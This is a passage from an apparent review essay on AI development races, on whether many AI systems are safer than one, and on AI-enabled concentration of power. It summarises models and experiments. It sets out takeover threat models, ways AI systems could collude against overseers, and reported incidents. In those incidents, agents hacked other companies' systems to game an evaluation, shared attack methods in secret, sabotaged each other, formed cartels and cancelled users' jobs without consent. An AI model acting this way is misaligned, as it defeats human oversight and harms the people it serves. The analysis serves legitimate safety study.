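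The starting point also affects how much of the gap between racing and the common rule the contest for the prize explains. In the baseline, the contest explains 91% of the gap if Gan removes it first, but only 39% if Gan first makes each developer count all the hazard from its own research. The average across the two orders is 65% in the baseline and 44% when the starting point is 25%. The contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects, so neither alone produces a race at full speed.

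### Whether an extra developer adds danger

With N = 1, the hurdle is r, so a developer without rivals would go as slowly as the common rule requires. In this model, the risk of accidents is therefore lowest when there is only one developer. This result holds only if the developer knows that nobody is catching up, and the model does not cover what it would do with its power.

The table divides a fixed amount of hazard among the developers, so adding a fourth changes incentives without adding another source of accidents. Gan also considers a case where each developer adds a fixed hazard equal to a third of the baseline total. The number of developers then no longer affects how much of its own hazard each one takes into account. More rivals make it more tempting to hurry, but they also shrink each developer's expected share of the winnings. The contest's part of the hurdle is 6.75% with two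 developers, 7.5% with three, 7.2% with four and 6.75% with five, so each developer may slow down a little as the field grows beyond three. Total risk still rises with each added developer in the cases Gan calculates, from one to five, because each is another possible source of an accident.

Gan assumes that each new developer has as much compute as the existing ones, which is generous to newcomers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead divide a fixed pool of resources among developers. According to Gan, they find that dividing the pool among more developers shifts resources towards speed, so the effect has the same direction in both models.

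### What would slow the race in the model

One careful developer reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, as the common rule would require, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. The other two developers still race each other, and both still produce hazard. When one developer holds back slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with what every developer keeps whether or not it wins, but they speed up if the prize is small.

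A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't hold either, since each could gain by breaking it. Gan reaches the same conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments from September 2026. The accord leaves developers free to choose their speed, so it does not slow the race in the model. Its audits could still reduce risk by increasing safety work. But if every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, they would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers. The risk would fall to 54%, whereas the same safety share under a common rule would reduce it to 4%. Gan does not model how well the audits themselves would work.

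The model's most surprising remedy is for every developer to publish all its capability findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, so the contest ends. Each developer's research also moves everyone's arrival date and the shared hazard in the same proportion, so each developer weighs the two as the whole industry would and slows to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers keep their best models private for months, as the gaps between internal and released models show, and a head start of a few months brings back part of the contest. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, a problem Gan doesn't consider.

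All these gains from delay depend on safety researchers continuing to learn while capability stands still. If they learned nothing, a slower takeoff would only add months of exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. The common rule in the table also stretches takeoff to almost six years, which is hard to imagine. The version with at most a year of delay is more realistic but leaves a 47% risk.

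### When rivals pause

In Gan's model, each developer picks one speed and keeps it, so none can slow down in response to a rival. Developers also make a single decision in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Models in which firms watch each other and react allow for more restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research raises a threshold at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and a catastrophe can happen only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. Two firms that start level with the threshold can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. Pacing together is better for both if the hazard from racing is above

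(1 − g)(α − β).

If racing raises both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety advances at half its top speed, a hazard of 5% a year is enough to make pacing better for both firms. But pacing may still not happen, since each firm may want to pull ahead while the other holds back. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the hazard is low, and only pacing when it is high. In between, both are stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

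Faster safety progress and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain. A delay before rivals see a firm's internal models makes pacing harder, because the firm can build a bigger lead before they respond. By this argument, the growing gap between internal and released models is itself a problem.

The earlier paper *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) looks at firms that cannot resume development once they stop. Only further development is dangerous, so a firm that stops can keep earning from what it has already built without adding to the risk. If its rival stands still, a firm wants to continue as long as another month of work would raise its profits by a larger percentage than that month's chance of disaster. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past the point where these two percentages are equal, because a firm that stops there knows that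 the other will notice and stop too.

If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop, and trust is low, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate trust, somewhat faster news can do harm, because a firm that expects to hear soon about its rival's stop may wait for that news before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops.

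These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams were safest when they knew nothing. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about what developers know and whether they can act on it. In a one-shot race, knowing that a rival is close behind only tempts a developer to cut corners. If developers can still change course, learning that a rival has slowed down gives them a reason to slow down too. Real developers can change course, so the later models probably describe them better on this point.

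*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) is much more pessimistic. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy a winner-takes-all AI, and a catastrophe ruins both, whoever caused it. Because the loss from a catastrophe is the same for a player who goes first or second, it cancels out when players compare the two options. A worse catastrophe therefore deters no one and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

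Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether one player's restraint makes the world safer. Tan assumes the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting removes no risk and gives up the prize. If the rival responds to restraint, or if two reckless developers are more dangerous than one, waiting has some value, and the size of the catastrophe affects whether to wait. Tan's assumption fits a race near its end between enemies who cannot see each other's work. It is less suited to companies in one country that hire each other's staff. Tan proposes changing the payoffs by making a developer liable for the harm to both players or by making the winner share the prize.

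Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. The first test of this prediction partly contradicted it, because one company paused training, though this is much less than an industry-wide slowdown. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. He later said the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt.

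### Amodei's proposal to pace development

In line with these models, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too, though Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by more than 1,300 computer scientists, asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow progress across the industry. According to Fortune (2026), the letter acknowledges that the technical and governance tools for this do not exist yet.

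In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically since about the summer, and the Hugging Face breach showed how badly a group of agents could behave. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The plan has three steps:

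1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Pacing in this sense means that developers take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that the evaluators confirm they have done so. It does not require training to stop.

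The argument depends on what researchers could do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time could not seriously deceive people or carry out serious attacks, which left nothing useful to study. Today's models can, and Amodei believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Gan's version with a year of delay also shows a large benefit, a fall from 75% to 47%, but that result depends on an assumed rate of learning. If researchers learn most from the strongest models, a delay late in takeoff helps more than an early one. Gan's scenario also supports a late delay, since three quarters of the hazard at full speed falls in the last three of the 18 months.

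The first step would not slow anyone down in Gan's model. It could help in Fudenberg and Koh's models, because evaluators inside a company can reveal a secret advance sooner, but only if rivals learn what the evaluators find.

The second step raises a competition law problem, because rivals who agree to slow down look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. An article in Lawfare describes a leading developer that expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do so, and argues that the antitrust problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. The suspicion of a cartel has some basis in the models, since Gan's common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff and does not count what customers lose by waiting for better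 AI.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that an unregulated commercial race is dangerous but objects to the industry policing itself. Anthropic was ahead in the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader. This is a good reason to have someone other than the developers set the pace, but it doesn't show that the present pace is safe.

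### Experiments with people and language models

Experiments can test some of the behaviour these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies, with 338 people in the main analysis. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 0.2 probability of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they tied. Winners could then lose everything. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had always played Unsafe, and half that for one who had played it half the time.

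With a 90% maximum, two players who always choose Safe each end up with 59 points in a typical race of nine rounds, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7. People still chose Unsafe often, and the preregistered comparison showed no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

The rival's last move mattered more. When two players were level and a participant had just played Safe, the participant's odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. In one analysis, players who had fallen behind after both chose Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe (p = 0.048), but the result was not significant when the researchers excluded players' first moves (p = 0.113). The researchers had not planned any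 of these analyses in advance.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of the number of developers, because every race had two players. Each winner risked only their own earnings, so the players did not share a hazard. The experiment does support the idea that people copy recklessness, which could turn one careless developer into several.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. Behaviour varied widely from person to person, but most models each kept to a narrow range.

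Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five players, all of them OpenAI models. These races are the closest thing to a direct test of whether more competitors lead to more risk, and group size had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33%) than when leading (20%). The pattern reversed when the prompt described a company executive who likes taking risks.

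Such models may not understand the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. In another test, showing players the consequences of each move raised their use of Unsafe from 52% to 61%. The results may therefore reflect the prompt's wording more than any strategy, and they are weak evidence of how stronger AI systems would behave if they ran a race themselves.

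### Competition that rewards safety

In all the race models, developers win by being fast. But competition can also encourage caution if customers, recruits or governments reward it, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that a developer publishes.

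The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing the most serious risks in 2025. Most of these measures are voluntary, and a published framework does not show that a company would give up a lead to follow it.

Outside scrutiny can also set back developers that release dangerous models. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another model after officials found it had similar capabilities. But these restrictions depended on what the models could do, so they did not especially reward the more careful developer.

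Rewards of this kind work best against harms that buyers notice, such as a model leaking their data or deleting their files. A business customer has much less reason to pay extra for a slightly lower chance of a global catastrophe, because it would get only a tiny share of the benefit. Developers can also keep their internal models secret, so recruits and journalists may not know which company is being careful at the stage that matters most.

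Amodei also admits that a company can do more to pull others towards better practices if it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. By November, he no longer relied on example alone and proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

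## Whether many AI systems are safer than one

In Gan's model, each additional developer is another possible source of a catastrophic accident. But an AI system that escapes control is easier to stop if other systems of similar ability oppose it. Having more systems therefore makes at least one failure more likely but may make each failure less harmful. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how many working systems it takes to protect people and whether the systems fail at the same time.

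### The takeover argument

Power is useful for almost any goal. An AI system that runs a factory can produce more if it has more money and computing power, and it produces nothing if people switch it off. A misaligned system that plans ahead may therefore try to gain power and keep it, even if nobody gave it that goal and it has nothing against people. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, develops this idea into a six-step argument about the period up to 2070:

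1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, military strategy and persuasion. These systems make plans and understand what power over people would let them do.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but still look attractive enough to deploy.
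4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, which means that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each step is conditional on the ones before it. Carlsmith estimated the chance of all six steps at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later.

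Nobody would knowingly deploy a system that obviously misbehaves, so the worry in step 3 is that a system can be useful and behave well in tests but seek power later, in situations the testers didn't try. Carlsmith compares such systems to chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be cleverer than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines in return for food, and a government facing a pandemic would find it hard to refuse their help, even if it suspected they would seize power when they got the chance.

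Other AI systems matter most at step 5. A power-seeking system might copy itself onto hacked computers, steal money or pay people to work for it. But it would face the defences of its time, which other AI systems may have strengthened. If one system has already disabled every rival, as the attacker tries to do in the Lag-Attack-Defence model, people's safety depends only on that system's goals.

### How many aligned systems are enough

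Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to argue that many systems are safer than one. Suppose each new superintelligent system has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned. People might then survive because enough systems are on their side, or because humanity can join a coalition, as small states do.

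This argument needs an assumption about how many advocates are enough. Suppose there are ten equally powerful systems, and each is aligned with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k of them are aligned is

C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k systems out of ten. Adding up the relevant values of k gives the table.

| What people need | p = 90% | p = 30% | p = 10% |
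|---|---|---|---|
| A single system, aligned | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| All ten aligned | 0.35 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| At least six of ten aligned | 0.998 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| At least one of ten aligned | almost 1 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

The offence-defence balance helps determine which row applies. If attack is much easier than defence, one misaligned system can cause a catastrophe whatever the other nine do, for instance by releasing an engineered virus. Safety then requires all ten to be aligned, so ten systems are more dangerous than one at every value of p.

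If the larger side wins, people need at least six of the ten systems on their side. Majority rule generally makes the more likely result even more likely. If p is the chance that each system sides with people, ten systems are therefore safer than one when p is 90% and much more dangerous when it is 30%. Ten systems are as safe as one when p is about 58%.

If a single aligned system can protect people by warning them in time or vetoing what the others want to do, ten systems are safer than one at every value of p, and the gain is largest when alignment usually fails. The conclusion of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment holds in this case, because ten systems raise people's chances from 0.10 to 0.65. But if people need a majority of the systems on their side, their chances fall to about 1 in 7,000.

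Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that AI systems might fight long wars with each other that kill human bystanders, even if many of the systems are aligned. Let c be the chance of such a war. If p is 10% and one advocate is enough, ten systems are still better than one as long as 0.65 × (1 − c) is above 0.10, which allows c to be as high as about 85%. If p is 90% and the larger side wins, c has to stay below about 10%. Having many systems therefore helps less when alignment is likely to succeed, and a modest risk of war would cancel the benefit.

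### Systems that fail together

Real AI systems are not independent. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they probably have the same flaws. Different models may also share architectures, training data and training methods. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of agents trained against the same reward model, a program that scores answers during training. These agents all inherit the reward model's biases.

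The calculation can be changed to include a common cause, such as a flaw in a method that every developer uses. With probability one half, this cause makes all ten systems succeed or fail together. Otherwise, each system succeeds or fails independently. Each is still aligned with probability p, but the correlation between any two is now 0.5.

| What people need | p = 90%, independent | p = 90%, half shared | p = 30%, independent | p = 30%, half shared |
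|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten aligned | 0.35 | 0.62 | almost 0 | 0.15 |
| At least six aligned | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| At least one aligned | almost 1 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

If p is 90% and the larger side wins, the chance of failure rises about thirtyfold, from 0.2% to 5%. Adding more systems barely helps, because even a thousand would fail together 5% of the time. If the common cause always decides, ten systems are exactly as safe as one. Correlation helps where ten systems were more dangerous than one, because it makes them behave more like a single system.

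The same reasoning applies to safety techniques. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques across seven ways they can fail, and points out that a second layer of protection adds nothing if it fails in exactly the same cases as the first.

Nobody has measured how strongly alignment failures correlate across developers, and the nearest evidence concerns ordinary mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors range from 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably exaggerate how alike the models are, because even very different forecasters would get the same hard questions wrong, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement change drastically with the baseline researchers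 choose. Models that make the same bad forecast also don't necessarily have the same goals.

In experiments, AI agents also behave more alike than people do. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and AI agents chose routes after receiving the same forecast about other drivers. The agents tended to react in the same way, while people spread out. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged travel times below 60 minutes, but no agent did.

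Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. This was harmless, but in another test agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They all flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

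Giving identical agents different inputs can make them act less alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) had nine agents each choose one of two services or wait. A group could complete eight jobs if at least six agents asked for one service and at least two for the other. Groups left capacity unused when all nine agents received the same random number, and left less unused when each agent received its own. For two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both conditions, so the difference came from how correlated their choices were. Giving agents different random numbers can't correct a harmful goal that they all share.

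### Takeover by several systems

Even if no single system can take over, people can lose power. Carlsmith points out that no single person or institution rules the world, but chimpanzees are still at the mercy of humans as a group. If nearly all the most capable systems seek power in misaligned ways, and these systems drive most economic and scientific growth, people are in a weak position even if the systems compete with each other.

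*On first critical tries in AI alignment* distinguishes several ways in which this could happen:

- **One system acts alone.** It can disempower everyone without help from other AI systems.
- **Several systems coordinate.** None could win alone, but together they can.
- **Several systems act separately within a short time.** They have no agreement and may even be fighting each other, but people cannot deal with all of them at once.
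- **Several systems act separately over a longer time.** People have more time to correct each attempt, but fail to do so.

The usual protection against one AI system acting alone is to have other systems restrain it, but this makes coordination among them more dangerous. If only other powerful systems can restrain a superintelligent hacker, and people therefore give them control of cybersecurity, oversight and perhaps weapons, the whole group could overpower people if it chose to. The danger is smaller if some of the restraint comes from software that has no goals of its own or from tools that people can check themselves, and if the systems have no way to plan together in secret.

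Cutting off communication between AI systems does not prevent them from trying to seize power at the same time, because the same event can prompt many of them to act. A war or natural disaster, for example, might make an attempt more likely to succeed. One system's visible attempt could also prompt others, if they expect to share in its success or fear that its failure will lead to stricter controls for all. People have time to contain an escaped system and fix the flaw if the next escape comes six months later, but much less time if it comes days later.

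*Scheming AIs* (2023) allows for humans to be disempowered without any individual AI system working towards it. Gradual disempowerment could also happen this way.

### Whether AI systems would side with each other

Two misaligned systems with quite different goals can have a reason to cooperate against people. Suppose each would rather have a 50% chance of controlling everything than a certainty that people will restrict it. Both then gain from joining forces and tossing a coin to decide which of them takes control. But either could also gain by siding with people, who can offer it something now, while a partner willing to betray people may later betray it too.

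*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that designers can make collusion a losing strategy. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and can succeed even if some refuse to join. It is harder among many systems with different histories and opposed tasks, such as one that writes a plan and others that look for faults in it. Narrow communication channels also make collusion harder, as do one-off decisions, because systems then can't reward or punish each other for past behavior.

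If one informer can ruin a conspiracy, its size strongly affects whether a member gains by informing. Suppose a plot needs ten systems, and a member expects each of the other nine to keep quiet independently with probability 0.9. If that member also keeps quiet, the plot succeeds with probability 0.9^9, or about 0.39. If the winners divide everything equally, the member's expected share is about 4% of the total. A system that cares only about its share would do better to inform if people reliably offered it more than that. With two conspirators, the expected share is 45%, which people are unlikely to match. The calculation also assumes that people would keep their promise to a system that has just admitted to joining a plot.

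These protections may not work on systems much cleverer than their designers. Ten superintelligent systems that would all benefit from colluding might find a way to do it that nobody anticipated, perhaps by predicting each other's choices well enough not to need to communicate. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* is most convincing for systems that answer separate questions and then stop. Agents that run for weeks, exchange messages and come from the same model meet most of the paper's conditions for easy collusion.

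Current agents collude in some settings. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods in a simulated market, where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. This collusion was against customers and served the goal the researchers had given each agent, so it is weak evidence of whether agents would unite against their own controllers.

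The Hugging Face breach is closer to that case, because OpenAI had meant its agents to work separately. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that the agents found a way to leave each other messages and shared methods of attack, and that at least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. There is no public evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others, which is a bad sign for plans that depend on one agent informing on the others. But agents probably found the messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests.

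Similar AI systems do not always cooperate. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without knowing about the others. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to disable each other's accounts and shut down each other's processes. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, though in some an agent first locked the others out. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

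Training could make agents more deferential to each other or more hostile. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks its agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained them to take orders from a coordinating agent. When Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to form cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated business. The behaviour disappeared after Anthropic dropped this training. Developers want agents that cooperate on the task but refuse to join in misconduct, and nobody yet knows how to train either trait without weakening the other.

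### Learning from failures

A world with many AI systems may give people more chances to learn from mistakes. If one system gains control of everything, its developers have to get its goals right before that point, because they cannot try again. If no system can gain that much control, a misaligned one can still cause damage, but developers can study what went wrong, and a better system may soon replace it. Alignment methods for language models developed through trial and error, and it is hard to see how researchers could have worked them out before such models existed.

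Having many systems also reveals flaws sooner. If each system has a 10% chance of being misaligned, ten independent systems have a 65% chance of including at least one that is. A failure in one system is useful if people notice it, survive it and correct the others in time, but having more systems is more dangerous if a single misaligned one is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives several reasons not to rely on warnings and corrections. A correction may change only the behaviour that people saw. For example, penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting which attempts would fail, so the warnings may stop while the problem remains. Some developers may also carry on despite the warnings. With climate change, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach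 a consensus in the 1980s, yet emissions remained a problem decades later.

Nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, which shows that a scare can change behaviour. But people need time between failures to learn from them, and they have less of it when AI progresses quickly or when a flaw affects every system at once. Competition may also select for less aligned systems over time, which would undo some of what people had learned.

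### When groups of aligned agents behave worse

The arithmetic assumes that a group of aligned systems is at least as safe as one. Experiments give reason to doubt this. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight programmer agents, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both, so the result shows which goal they gave up.

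Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But greater capability did not always widen the gap. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

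Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients and to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, which averaged 24 points across the models. The explanation fits the recommender less well, since the behaviours consistently accounted for part of that gap only with Opus 4.7.

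Several obvious remedies, including a group chat and having agents review each other's work, were unreliable. The best approach was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this raised the average safety score by 32 points over an ordinary team. Giving an agent a clear duty and the power to act therefore mattered more than adding agents to check each other informally, which helped little.

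Agents that work for different people have the additional problem that they may not share a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The comparison used 77 scenarios, most of them run 20 times. The agents shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes.

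| Shared resource and measure | Model | One coordinator | Team that could communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue, share of best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, urgent and displaced patients both booked, facts spread over several calls | GPT-5.6-sol | 93% | 57% |
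| Clinic, urgent and displaced patients both booked, facts spread over several calls | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |

With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Some other agents were too forceful. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

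In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had nearly always received the relevant request but often had not read it yet. When a rule blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 73% of the runs they had previously failed, compared with 46% when they repeated the runs without the rule.

Paliskara and colleagues found that better instructions could reverse the result. In the clinic, the team of Opus 5 agents succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 84% for the coordinator. The team's success rate rose to 95% when the agents were told not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers and to finish the booking during the call. These tests measured what people lose by dividing work among several agents. They did not measure the risk of giving everything to one misaligned system, because the coordinator had no goals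 of its own.

Another Anthropic experiment bears on whether a single advocate could protect people. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts all four agents knew favored the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, but groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%. An aligned system that notices a danger may therefore be unable to convince the rest, even if none of the others is hostile.

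### How far the experiments carry over

All these experiments are small compared with an economy full of AI agents, partly because they are expensive. Running Opus 5 teams once through 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. The agents worked for hours on tasks with limited stakes, and none could have gained lasting power. The results are therefore better evidence about neglect, poor communication and conflict than about whether superintelligent systems would unite against people.

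Most of the groups also consisted of copies of one model, so the results probably overstate how similarly agents would behave elsewhere. Anthropic expects agents outside experiments to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and developers. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that today's groups rely mostly on elaborate prompts, but that developers will eventually train agents as a group. Such training could fix the neglect that Srinivasan and colleagues found, but it could also make agents better at colluding.

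The effect sizes are unlikely to carry over to other settings, since the gap for the same model was 59 points on one task and 3 on another. The more general finding, that tests of a single agent do not predict how a group will behave, has broader support because it comes from several kinds of task and models from more than one company. The remedies are harder to transfer, because someone with authority over every agent has to appoint a safety lead or set a rule about reading messages. There may be no one with that authority when the agents belong to rival companies or states.

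## One controller with obedient AI: concentration of power

A single controller could prevent many of the failures in those experiments by making every agent follow one plan. The same controller could also turn all the agents against everybody else, and obedient agents would comply. Until now, anyone who wanted to rule by force has needed the help of many people, some of whom might refuse.

### Why rulers have needed other people

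A dictator needs soldiers to hold the capital, officials to carry out orders and workers to produce what the state taxes. Any of them can refuse, stall, desert or talk to a journalist. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that the need for their cooperation spreads power through society even under a dictatorship, and that advanced AI could remove that need.

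Soldiers don't always refuse, and according to Forethought there were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains them with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Most soldiers want to avoid shooting each other and to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore seize a radio station and a few important buildings to make it look as if the whole army has already joined them. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest do nothing because they don't know what their colleagues think. In mature democracies, soldiers expect each other to stay loyal to the constitution, so few people attempt coups.

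Coup leaders can also lose power after seizing it. In Ghana, discontent with a military government became so widespread that the officers handed power back, because they could not run the country without everyone else's cooperation.

Replacing human commanders with AI can make it less likely that anyone refuses an illegal order. If a plot needs ten commanders, and each would independently obey such an order with probability 0.8, all ten obey with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11. If ten copies of one AI system take their places, the probability stays close to 0.8, because the copies will probably all respond in the same way. Real commanders watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent, and 0.11 may be too low. But whoever trains the AI system can also test its response in private and retrain it if it refuses, which no general can do with an officer corps.

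Workers would lose their leverage over rulers too. Daniel Kokotajlo, the founder of the AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans". Strikes achieve little if machines can do the strikers' jobs. Governments funded by oil also tend to be less accountable than those funded by their citizens' taxes, and relying on taxes from AI companies could have a similar effect.

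### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three risk factors, all of which require AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Two also depend on governments or armies deploying this AI widely.

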